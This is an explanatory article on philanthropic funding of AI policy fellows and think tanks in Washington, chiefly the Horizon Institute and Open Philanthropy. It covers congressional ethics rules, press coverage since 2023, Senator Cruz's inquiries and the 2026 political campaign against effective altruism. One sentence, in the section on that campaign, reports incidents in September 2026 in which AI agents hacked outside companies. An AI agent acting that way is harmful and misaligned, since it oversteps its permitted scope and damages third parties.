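# Philanthropic funding of AI policy fellowships and think tanks, and the charge of undemocratic influence

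## Who pays for outside AI policy staff in Washington, and how does it work?

Some of the people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy in Washington are paid by private donors rather than the government. They work as fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, usually for a year or two. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress since 1973, and universities, companies and national laboratories send people too. In AI policy, though, much of the money has come from one married couple, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through a grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The arrangement has been disputed since Politico described it in October 2023 in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Critics say billionaires are capturing the policy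 of a whole technology, while defenders say the donors fund expertise that Congress will not pay for and that industry would otherwise provide.

### The grantmaker

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. It became a separate organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures supplies most of the money, so the same grant can appear as Open Philanthropy's in the press and as Good Ventures' in tax records. The couple has given more than $4 billion this way. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists global health, animal rights, AI safety and the effective altruism community among the causes they have funded.

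On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In its press release, Coefficient Giving (2025) attributed the change to its move from one main philanthropic partner to several major donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had by then given more than $300 million on its advice, but mostly for global health. The new name is therefore weak evidence that the AI policy grants come from more donors than before.

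Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find how to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI, meaning mass death or a loss of human control. This focus troubles critics who would rather Washington deal with bias, fraud and invasions of privacy. Moskovitz has publicly identified with the movement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. An Open Philanthropy spokesman told Politico that the group also funds many people in AI policy who do not particularly share its concern about catastrophe.

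### How the Horizon fellowship works

The best-known channel for placing such staff is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit. In 2019, its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot was recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank he had helped launch. Many applicants knew the technology well but had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire, Zwetsloot recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy, already CSET's main funder, agreed to try a fellowship for such people. Zwetsloot had no legal entity yet, so his team worked as consultants to the foundation, which set aside about $2.9 million for the first cohort in 2022. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit and spent $2.66 million in its first independent year.

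Since then, Good Ventures, which Moskovitz and Tuna fund, has paid grants to Horizon on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. The grants are general support, not tied to any particular fellow or office. Horizon pays the salary of each fellow, who works full time for a host office that directs the work.

The largest gift on record to Horizon is the $11.8 million that Good Ventures gave in 2023. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings, counts $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, so Good Ventures accounts for about 39% of the total. Another 59% or so came through charities that mainly manage donor-advised funds, including National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million), the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($6.5 million) and Vanguard Charitable ($3.4 million). With a donor-advised fund, a donor gives money to the charity, takes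 the tax deduction at once and later recommends where the money should go. Public filings name the charity but not the donor, so they don't show whether any of that 59% came from Moskovitz and Tuna. The public record therefore doesn't establish whether the couple still pays for most of Horizon or whether its funding is now diverse. When Politico asked in 2023 what share came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot did not answer.

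Horizon takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, a directory of donors. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it also turns away donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. That restriction is real but loose, since a donor who simply expects that more AI specialists in government will mean more attention to catastrophic risk can still give.

Horizon itself selects the fellows. Applicants for the 2027 cohort answer written questions, sit interviews and do a short paid work test, and Horizon checks their references, according to the call reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). They need to know their technology but don't need policy experience. Open Philanthropy told Politico that it took no active part in screening, training or placement, even in the pilot round. In an August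 2022 document, however, Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it added that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon denies that it screens for beliefs about AI risk.

Self-selection could tilt the applicant pool even without any screening. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a page on the effective altruism movement's website, advertises the programme under the heading of global catastrophic risks, where people already worried about those risks are more likely to see it. Still, the Washington Examiner found that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation of it.

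Training for the 2027 cohort runs part-time and remotely from January to March, with a closing weekend in Washington, and covers how the federal government works and skills such as memo writing. Matching follows in April and May. Fellows decide which offices to approach, Horizon makes introductions and helps with applications and interviews, and the offices decide whether to make offers. Most fellows receive several offers. Horizon therefore decides who is in the pool, and its introductions presumably have some influence on busy chiefs of staff, but it doesn't assign fellows to particular senators. During the placement, the host organisation supervises and directs all of the fellow's work.

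Junior fellows, typically people with less than three years of full-time experience and no doctorate, serve six months and can work only at think tanks. Other fellows serve twelve months in an agency, a congressional office or a think tank, and can renew for a second term. Zwetsloot has said that a fellow can spend one year at a think tank and the other in government, in either order.

Pay has risen quickly. The figures below come from The Chronicle of Philanthropy for 2023, Opportunity Desk (2025) for the 2026 cohort and Binghamton University for 2027. The last row is a separate programme that Horizon opened in July 2026. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes it.

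| Programme | Junior fellow | Fellow | Senior fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship, 2023 | $70,000 | $105,000 | none |
| Fellowship, 2026 cohort | $75,000 | $113,000 | none |
| Fellowship, 2027 cohort | $78,000 | $130,000 | $190,000 and up |
| AI Rapid Response, 2026 | none | $170,000 to $200,000 and up | $250,000 and up |

On top of this, the 2027 fellows get $17,000 towards benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving. In 2023 Zwetsloot argued against paying too much, since high pay would attract people who would not later work for a government salary. The Rapid Response programme, which sends experienced people to executive branch offices to start work on AI security immediately, departs from that reasoning. Pay for its senior fellows starts well above the ceiling of the ordinary federal pay scale, which is a little under $200,000.

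In a job advertisement for a *Senior Program Associate*, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and had 35 more in training and placement in 2026, its largest cohort so far. The Washington Examiner counted nine who had gone to Republican congressional offices and six to Democratic ones. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles. Policy roles include think tank jobs, so this figure doesn't measure how many stayed in government.

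### Grants to think tanks

Fellowships have drawn most of the attention, but the think tank grants are far larger. Politico reported the following.

| Recipient | Amount | When | Purpose or terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | $55 million | before its 2019 launch | founding support |
| CSET | $42 million | 2021 | further support |
| RAND Corporation | $5.5 million | April 2023 | potential risks from advanced AI, at the chief executive's discretion |
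| RAND Corporation | $10 million | May 2023 | biosecurity, at the chief executive's discretion |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | several grants, amounts not reported | one in 2020 | dangers of advanced AI; the 2020 grant went to the researcher Paul Scharre |

The CSET and RAND grants total $112.5 million. The public record directly links only two sums for Horizon to Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, $2.9 million and $11.8 million. Together they are less than a seventh of the CSET and RAND total.

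A research grant pays for a think tank's work rather than a fellow's time. The think tank hires and supervises its own researchers and publishes under its own name, and the funder influences the work mainly by choosing which subjects to pay for. CSET, which got almost all its funding from Open Philanthropy in 2023, told Politico that it keeps complete discretion over its projects and recommendations. That may well be true of each report, but a foundation that creates a think tank for a subject has already had a good deal of influence over which subjects people in Washington read about.

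Open Philanthropy gave RAND more discretion over its grant money. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could decide how to spend it within two broad fields, so Open Philanthropy was in effect backing one person's judgement. It knew his judgement well. He had been CSET's founding director, and Politico called him a luminary of the effective altruist community. He also sat for a time on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner. RAND responded that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. The channels also overlap, since Horizon has placed fellows at both RAND and CSET.

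A congressional fellow is closer to decisions than any of these researchers but has less freedom. The fellow can read draft bills and brief a senator, but the senator's staff choose the tasks and the senator is responsible for the result. If a donor's views reach the office this way, it is because of who was chosen as the fellow.

### Which law applies

Politico reported that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows on Capitol Hill and in federal agencies, and the Washington Examiner later repeated this. The claim is correct for agencies but appears to be wrong for Congress.

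The act allows federal agencies to borrow staff from state and local governments, universities and certain other organisations. In the official text, GovInfo's *Government Organization and Employees*, a nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is to offer professional advisory, research, educational or development services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The definition of "Federal agency" covers executive agencies, military departments, the courts and a list of bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden. It does not name the House, the Senate, their committees or their members' offices. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office has little in common with the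 bodies listed, and congressional fellows have a different legal basis anyway.

An assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. The agency and the person's home organisation agree in writing who pays, and the agency may cover all, part or none of the salary. Horizon pays for its own fellows. Federal conflict-of-interest law applies to the person during the assignment.

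Congress generally bans outside funding for its official work. When the House reformed its ethics rules in 1977, a commission concluded that no private company or other outsider should pay for the House's official business and called for a "wall" between official and unofficial funds, according to the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022). An ethics panel soon extended the ban to donated labour, reasoning that it has the same effect as donated money. The panel then made an exception for fellowships that mainly benefit the fellow's education and give no undue advantage to special interests. Outside-funded staff in the House work under that exception.

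House ethics rules require a fellowship programme to be independent of the congressional office. Members may choose their fellows but may not raise money for a programme that places fellows with them. An office should not give a fellow duties that benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, except by widening the fellow's knowledge. The House Ethics Committee gives the example of a scientist whose employer, a drug company, keeps paying her while she works for the Science Committee. The Science Committee may accept her if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. The Ethics Committee defines a fellow as someone in an established mid-career education programme who continues to receive their usual pay from a sponsoring employer. Horizon fellows fit that definition only loosely, since many of them are changing careers and receive their pay from Horizon for the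 fellowship.

The Senate has a similar ban and exception. Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Guide for Administrators* (2021), the supervising senator decides whether a programme is mainly educational or mainly a way to get the office's work done. The Senate also bars fellows from working on matters in which the company or industry paying for them has an interest, a rule quoted in *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group.

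These rules suit a drug company or a weapons laboratory, but it is much less clear how they apply to a foundation. Horizon, the sponsor, says it takes no policy positions, so it is hard to name a bill that would benefit it. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funds Horizon, does want particular policies, but it is not a company or industry with an interest in them. On a narrow reading of the rules, a fellow paid with Open Philanthropy's money may therefore help draft an AI bill. POGO's Tim Stretton reads the principle more broadly. He told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on any issue in which their funder has specific policy interests.

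Disclosure rules for fellows differ between the Senate and the House. A Senate fellow signs an agreement to follow the Senate's code of conduct, and the supervisor files a report on who pays the fellow and how much. When Stretton testified during the Covid pandemic, in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, the House required no such report and kept no records of fellows. The Senate's forms were available only on paper, at an office in Washington. POGO reviewed 442 reports that Senate fellows filed between 2016 and 2018 and found that about 14% gave no source of pay.

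A complete form can also hide the original donor. Stretton cites a fellow who listed the American Association for the Advancement of Science as the source of pay when the money came from IEEE-USA, an engineers' group with its own policy aims. Similarly, a form that names Horizon does not identify Good Ventures. Think tanks are not legally required to name their donors, but private foundations must list their grants in their tax returns, which is how the $11.8 million became public. The quarterly reports that disclose organisations' lobbying spending do not cover research grants or fellows' salaries.

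### Why offices accept outside staff

A member of the House may employ at most 18 permanent staff across Washington and the home district, and they must cover every subject from farm policy to veterans' benefits. Few offices can spare one of those posts for AI. Pay is low by technology industry standards, and staff leave often, taking their knowledge with them. These shortages make it easy for an office to accept a free specialist for a year. Despite the criticism, Stretton regards fellowships as a valuable resource and attributes their appeal to the lack of staff.

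Congress once had more technical help of its own. Scientists and analysts at its Office of Technology Assessment wrote about 750 technical studies for committees before Congress stopped funding the office in 1995. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act still lists the office as an agency.

Federal agencies also have trouble recruiting technologists because they hire slowly and pay less than companies do. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluator's case for donating to Horizon, reports that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs enter government. It also quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. The evaluator has reason to stress the shortage because it is recommending Horizon, but the programme's critics do not really dispute it. Zwetsloot says that fellowships are not a long-term solution and that government needs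 permanent in-house expertise.

However, the need for these fellows is hard to reconcile with the rules. The rules allow Congress to accept them because the programme is supposed to educate them, and Stretton insists that its purpose is not "to provide free labor for congressional offices". Horizon advertises both a start in public service for the fellow and technical understanding for the institution. The more an office depends on a fellow for work that its own staff cannot do, the harder it is to call the placement mainly educational, and in the Senate, the senator who receives the help decides whether it is.

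## What did the 2023 and 2024 reports show, and what did officials do next?

Horizon was little known until 13 October 2023, when Politico published Brendan Bordelon's article about it, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon documented well where the fellows worked and how much Open Philanthropy had given, but he had far less evidence about why the foundation funded them or whether they had changed any policy. Later articles and official letters still relied heavily on his claims about motive and effect.

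### Where the fellows worked

Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. He drew on documents, interviews and the biographies on Horizon's website. The fellows were few by Washington standards, but some worked in the offices that mattered most for AI. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, worked on AI legislation mainly with three senators, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or the related subject of biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who had recently proposed, with the Republican Josh Hawley, that companies should need a government licence to work on advanced AI.

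| Host office | What Politico reported | What the office replied |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Heinrich | An AI fellow, who attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023 | The senator decides policy, and the fellow always works under senior aides |
| Sen. Rounds | An AI fellow, who attended the same forum | No reply |
| Sen. Young | A biosecurity fellow | The fellow has little to do with AI policy and mostly supports Young's seat on a national biotechnology commission |
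| Sen. Blumenthal | An AI fellow who came directly from OpenAI | The senator makes his own decisions; the office would not say whether the fellow was working on licensing |
| House Science Committee | An AI fellow | The fellow works under the policy staff on the committee's own priorities |
| Senate Commerce Committee | An AI fellow, whom the committee later hired full-time | The fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which has some AI research provisions |
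| Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State | Current or former fellows | No reply reported |

None of the offices that answered denied having a fellow, so the placements are not in doubt, but it is harder to establish what the fellows did there. Bordelon wrote that they appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills. He cited a web page on which Open Philanthropy said fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation" and educating members, and photographs of two fellows at the September forum. The page describes the job in general terms and the photographs prove only attendance, so neither connects a fellow to a particular bill. Bordelon came closest to finding such a connection with Blumenthal's office, which refused to say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, but the refusal does not show whether the fellow was involved.

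The replies are also consistent with influence. Spokespeople for Heinrich and Blumenthal both stressed that the senator decides, but a fellow may have written the options the senator chooses from. Young's office and the Commerce Committee gave more useful answers because they said what their fellow worked on, which in both cases was mainly something other than new rules for AI.

### The 2022 recruitment document

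The suspicion that Horizon's fellows shared their donor's views came largely from the August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. Bordelon noted that by October 2023, Horizon's fellowship page no longer included that wording.

Zwetsloot denied that Horizon screens for belief in such risks and said its fellows disagree about them. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, denied that the foundation had taken an active part in choosing fellows. Both statements are compatible with the document. Someone interested in catastrophic risk can still conclude that it is small, and Levine's denial did not cover recruitment, which was the document's purpose.

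The document is therefore good evidence that Open Philanthropy hoped the early fellowship would attract people who shared its interests. It is not evidence about how Horizon chose among applicants, or about later cohorts. The missing wording doesn't answer these questions either, since Horizon may have changed its policy or only the way it described it.

### The ethics objections

Tim Stretton of POGO told Politico that fellows should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. He said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. The word "industry" is in square brackets in the published quotation, so Bordelon supplied it. Horizon is a nonprofit, not an AI company, so Stretton's description holds only if Open Philanthropy counts as part of the industry through its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.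 Levine rejected that view and said it was misguided to think that the foundation, its funders or its grantees acted from "pecuniary interests".

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman from Colorado, objected to paying fellows through an intermediary, Horizon. He had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, which reviews complaints about House members. He thought the arrangement suggested an attempt to mask the fellows' connection to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or leading AI firms. He compared it to a hypothetical case in which the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobbying group, used a nominally separate foundation to fund foreign policy experts in congressional offices. He wanted full disclosure of where such people come from.

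Levine gave a more ordinary explanation for the intermediary, saying that Horizon had taken over the payments once it existed as a legal entity. Horizon also listed its fellows and their host offices on its website, and Open Philanthropy described the fellowship on its own site, which weakens the charge of masking. But Levine would not say how much the foundation had spent on fellows since its first grant, saying the figure was "in flux" because some fellows might extend for another year. Zwetsloot would not give Open Philanthropy's share of Horizon's budget. Skaggs's case for disclosure is sound even if no one meant to hide anything.

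Neither Stretton nor Skaggs identified a rule that a fellow had broken. They were arguing about what the rules ought to forbid.

### Claims about effects on policy

Bordelon documented in detail only one attempt to influence Congress on a specific policy, and it did not involve a congressional fellow. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed proposal for AI licensing to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. Open Philanthropy's AI grant to RAND dates from the same month.

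Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesman, confirmed the email. He said that Alstott wanted the proposal kept private because it was not final, and that Open Philanthropy's money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations. The email shows that a researcher at a think tank the foundation funded was quietly promoting licensing to dozens of staff, but not that the foundation asked for this. Some of the advocacy was open. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post, and Alstott testified to a Senate panel in September about existential risks from AI. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

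The academic critics Bordelon quoted worried less about a covert push for licensing than about neglect of AI's other problems. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said a focus on existential danger would draw lawmakers away from the bias, misinformation, copyright problems and loss of privacy that AI was already causing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction". Raji also thought licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply. Levine answered that rules for the most advanced models would mainly burden the companies that already had vast resources.

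The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru had made a version of this criticism in Wired ten months before the Politico article. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru (2022) wrote that effective altruism had gained "alarming levels of influence" in Silicon Valley. She argued that it was driving the AI research agenda and speeding up the spread of harmful systems in the name of safety. Gebru was writing about laboratories and research, and Raji and Venkatasubramanian applied the same worry to Congress.

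Their argument depends on attention being scarce. Hiday replied that analysts can discuss catastrophic risk and other effects of AI at the same time. Venkatasubramanian thought this naive about Congress, which in his view would deal with AI once and then move on: "And if you only have one shot, what do you do?" That is plausible, but neither he nor Raji pointed to a bill on present harms that had stalled because staff were busy with catastrophic risk. Groups concerned with present harms, including Public Citizen and the American Civil Liberties Union, also held a briefing in Congress on AI and civil rights in late September 2023, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji answered that Open Philanthropy's network had far more money and was better organised.

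### Later reports

Other writers soon made stronger claims. Four days after the Politico article, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". Lazzaro described the fellowships as "Silicon Valley forces" trying to sway officials from the inside. This description in effect equated a foundation that had one main pair of donors with the technology industry.

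At the end of 2023 Politico shifted its focus from the money to the people in a feature called *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. An anonymous biosecurity researcher described "an epic infiltration", and other sources talked about group houses, polyamory and a "cult". In a more serious allegation, Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, said that when she worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, her superiors had pressed staff to present issues as catastrophic in order to win future grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated its first Open Philanthropy grant, in 2016, and that the foundation had not paid it to work on existential risks.

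Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman active on AI, gave some support to the scarcity argument in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. He said that very few groups were asking him to regulate facial recognition because of its bias. He also thought that the people who warned of existential threats believed what they said. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said that experts disagreed about such risks and that it was a mistake to read the foundation's focus on catastrophe as dismissing other research.

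On 23 February 2024, Politico's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (Bordelon, 2024) reported that safety groups had begun registered lobbying. The Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, both funded by donors such as Open Philanthropy, had hired their first lobbyists in late 2023 and had each spent close to $100,000 in the last quarter of the year. A blogger fairly complained in *Once You See the Big Tech Bias* that the article gave no figure for the other side's spending, without which readers cannot judge whether $100,000 is a lot.

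The New York Post followed on 8 March 2024 with a story by Dana Kennedy, whose headline accused effective altruism of "secretly placing followers" at the heart of Joe Biden's White House. According to a Senate letter that cites it, the story reported that Moskovitz was paying for AI fellows at the National Security Council and in the Defense and Commerce departments. The placements at Defense were already known. The story mainly added the accusation of secrecy, although Horizon published its placements.

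Politico's reporting later in 2024 showed that effective altruists had not taken over Washington. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from the chipmaker Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Lieu, who in 2023 had declared himself "freaked out" by the most advanced AI, now said he would need to know the specific threat before he legislated. If the fellows and think tanks had dominated the debate in 2023, an industry campaign was able to weaken their influence within months.

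### Cruz's letters to four agencies

Members of Congress first reacted in late 2023, when they warned the National Institute of Standards and Technology about an AI grant to RAND (*Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*). On 1 July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the National Science Foundation to inquire about outside-funded staff (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He sent nearly identical letters to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Transportation Department.

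Cruz's argument began with Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which gave agencies more than 100 tasks. In April 2024 the White House announced that agencies had finished every task due within 180 days and had hired 150 people for AI roles. Cruz asked who had done all the work, and suggested it may have been staff lent to agencies by outside organisations under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. He cited Bordelon's article for the concern that such fellows shape policy to benefit their funders.

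This was a guess based on a low hiring figure. In the letters, Cruz named four ways agencies could have coped: hiring more staff, pausing other projects, giving existing employees extra duties or bringing in outside fellows. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, quotes the same sentence but replaces the first three with an ellipsis, so it reads as if agencies "would have had to" bring on AI fellows. Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* repeated the shortened quotation. The guess is especially weak for the Federal Trade Commission, because Cruz conceded in a footnote to his letter to the agency that the order set no deadlines for independent agencies.

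His requests were more useful than his argument, because full answers would have shown how many people on outside payrolls had worked on the executive order and what they did. He asked each agency to list everyone working there under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act or a similar programme, with their title, office, duties and written agreement. He also asked which permanent employees had joined since October 2023 to work on AI, which had taken on AI duties, and how much of their time those duties took. The agencies had two weeks to answer.

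Cruz was also right about the lack of records. Agencies do not have to report IPA assignments to the Office of Personnel Management. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, saw advantages in the programme but found in 2022 that the personnel office lacked the data to know how often agencies used it, Axios reported. The National Science Foundation had asked for money to help support 1,630 such positions without identifying the organisations the people came from. That number covers far more than AI, but it gives an idea of how many assignments may go unrecorded.

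Cruz was much less careful about who was paying. The press release used the phrase "Big Tech", and in the four letters he blamed "large AI technology companies", which he said were influencing policy from the inside. His main examples, however, were two individual donors, Eric Schmidt and Moskovitz. Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had helped pay for staff in the White House science office. Moskovitz was by then head of the software company Asana. Cruz wrote that Moskovitz was paying "his fellows", although Horizon selected and paid them.

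In a footnote, Cruz named two officials who had once worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but he offered no evidence that either company still paid them. In a September 2024 letter to RAND, he called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, which it has never been. Cruz's evidence concerned a billionaire's private grants, which raise different questions from a company's placement of its own staff.

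Cruz also used the criticism for a different purpose. Like Venkatasubramanian, he linked Open Philanthropy's network to Schmidt's, but Venkatasubramanian wanted Washington to do more about AI systems that discriminate. Cruz objected to Schmidt's associates partly because they worked on that problem, and he called "algorithmic discrimination" an alarmist phrase meant to justify policing and possibly censoring AI. He repeated Raji's argument that heavy rules protect the biggest companies but left out the conclusion she drew from it, that Congress should write different rules.

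Neither the agencies nor Cruz appears to have published any answers, and no findings from the inquiry have come to light. Cruz had complained in the letters that the agencies had already ignored questions from his staff. As a senior minority member, he could ask for documents but could not issue subpoenas alone. Axios had suggested that a Republican victory in November might turn the letters into a long investigation. Republicans won the Senate, and Cruz became chairman in January 2025, but by then the Biden administration was leaving office. In April 2025 he opened an inquiry into another nonprofit, the Future of Privacy Forum. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, that inquiry concerned the group's support for Biden's executive order and for rules on algorithmic discrimination, not the funding of fellows.

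### The foreign-agent request

On 21 November 2024, shortly after the election, Cruz turned to a different law, the Foreign Agents Registration Act. In a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he questioned whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered under it. The act requires people who do political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign principal, which can be a government or a private organisation, to register with the Justice Department and disclose the relationship and the money involved.

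The centre had commented on US federal proposals, spoken at a Senate AI forum and joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Cruz cited its annual report as evidence that its staff had lobbied policymakers in Washington. That week it was holding a conference in San Francisco with the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body.

An organisation that engages in political activity is a foreign agent only if it acts for a foreign principal, and Cruz was unclear about who that principal was. He described the centre as the principal, yet asked whether it had registered as an agent. He may have meant that the centre worked for the British government, but the joint conference and some research collaborations show cooperation, not direction or payment. His argument was stronger if he meant that the centre's American branch, which he called a shell with a "virtual office", or its visiting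 staff were acting for the British parent. The act exempts purely academic work, but Cruz cited Justice Department advice to argue that the centre had lost this exemption by advocating policies.

In this letter Cruz wrote that the centre "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy", since it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. He mentioned neither Open Philanthropy nor effective altruism. He also claimed that when people warn about AI safety, they mean disinformation, bias and harm to the environment. Raji had accused the safety movement of pushing aside bias and misinformation, among other subjects, but Cruz treated the two camps as one movement for regulation.

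The centre told FedScoop, in *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*, that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required. The Justice Department did not immediately comment. Cruz had asked for documents by 12 December 2024, but no reply or finding appears to have been made public. A prosecution became less likely in 2025, when the department limited criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage and told its staff to focus on civil enforcement and guidance, according to *The Foreign Agents Registration Act*, a review by the law firm Saul Ewing. Some members of Congress still want to use the act against AI advocacy. In July 2026 six House Republicans, in a letter from Rep. Gooden's office (2026), asked the department to investigate groups with links to China that oppose American data centres.

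### The 2026 campaign against effective altruism

Conservative interest in the fellowships themselves returned in November 2025, when the Washington Examiner repeated the Horizon story with new placements. It reused Stretton's 2023 remark about the AI industry and its staffers, but its main examples were now fellows who had worked on export controls that limit advanced chip sales by part of that industry.

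The Trump administration criticised effective altruism ten months later, during a dispute over how fast to develop AI. In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other industry leaders called for slower progress, after several incidents in which AI agents had hacked outside companies. Trump called the danger a hoax. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "The robots will not be taking over." The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, traced the push for AI safety to an ideology he called "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said that organisations linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted rules harmful to American competitiveness.

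These remarks were part of a planned effort. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, described an official social media campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported on a memo they had obtained that was circulating in the White House. Its author, a Trump political adviser who works outside the White House, accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and of having "built the AI-doom pipeline". The adviser placed Amodei among the movement's founders and mentioned that his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to a man who once led an AI safety philanthropy. Her husband is Holden Karnofsky, former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and Bordelon had reported the marriage in 2023. Both Amodeis have said they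 do not identify with effective altruism.

A complaint from researchers worried about present harms reached opponents of regulation at least partly through Bordelon's article. Cruz cited it, and the Washington Examiner reused one of its quotations. There is no similar proof that the 2026 campaign borrowed from either, though its accusations of cultishness and hidden coordination resemble those in Politico's features. By 2026 the charge had also changed a good deal. Raji had feared that the movement would help the leading AI companies by steering Congress towards the wrong rules, while Sacks feared that it would hold American companies back by winning any strict rules at all. The published attacks did not address Stretton's and Skaggs's concern about who pays congressional fellows and how offices should disclose it.

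In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Fortune's Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini (2026) argued that the real target was public worry about AI, which opponents of regulation were using culture-war language to discredit before it could lead to laws. They reported that some observers feared the attacks would break up the emerging bipartisan agreement on AI rules. If the campaign was meant to calm the public, it had not obviously worked. In a Politico poll they cited, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. A belief this common is hard to dismiss as a fringe view, although the poll can't show whether donors' money helped spread it.

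The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped start the movement, answered the administration in October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). He pointed to the $1.4 billion that donors had directed to effective charities through GiveWell, which expects the money to save more than 340,000 lives. This is a good answer to the line about shrimp and families, but it doesn't address the older complaint about donors' power in Washington, because a foundation can save lives abroad and still have too much influence over Congress.

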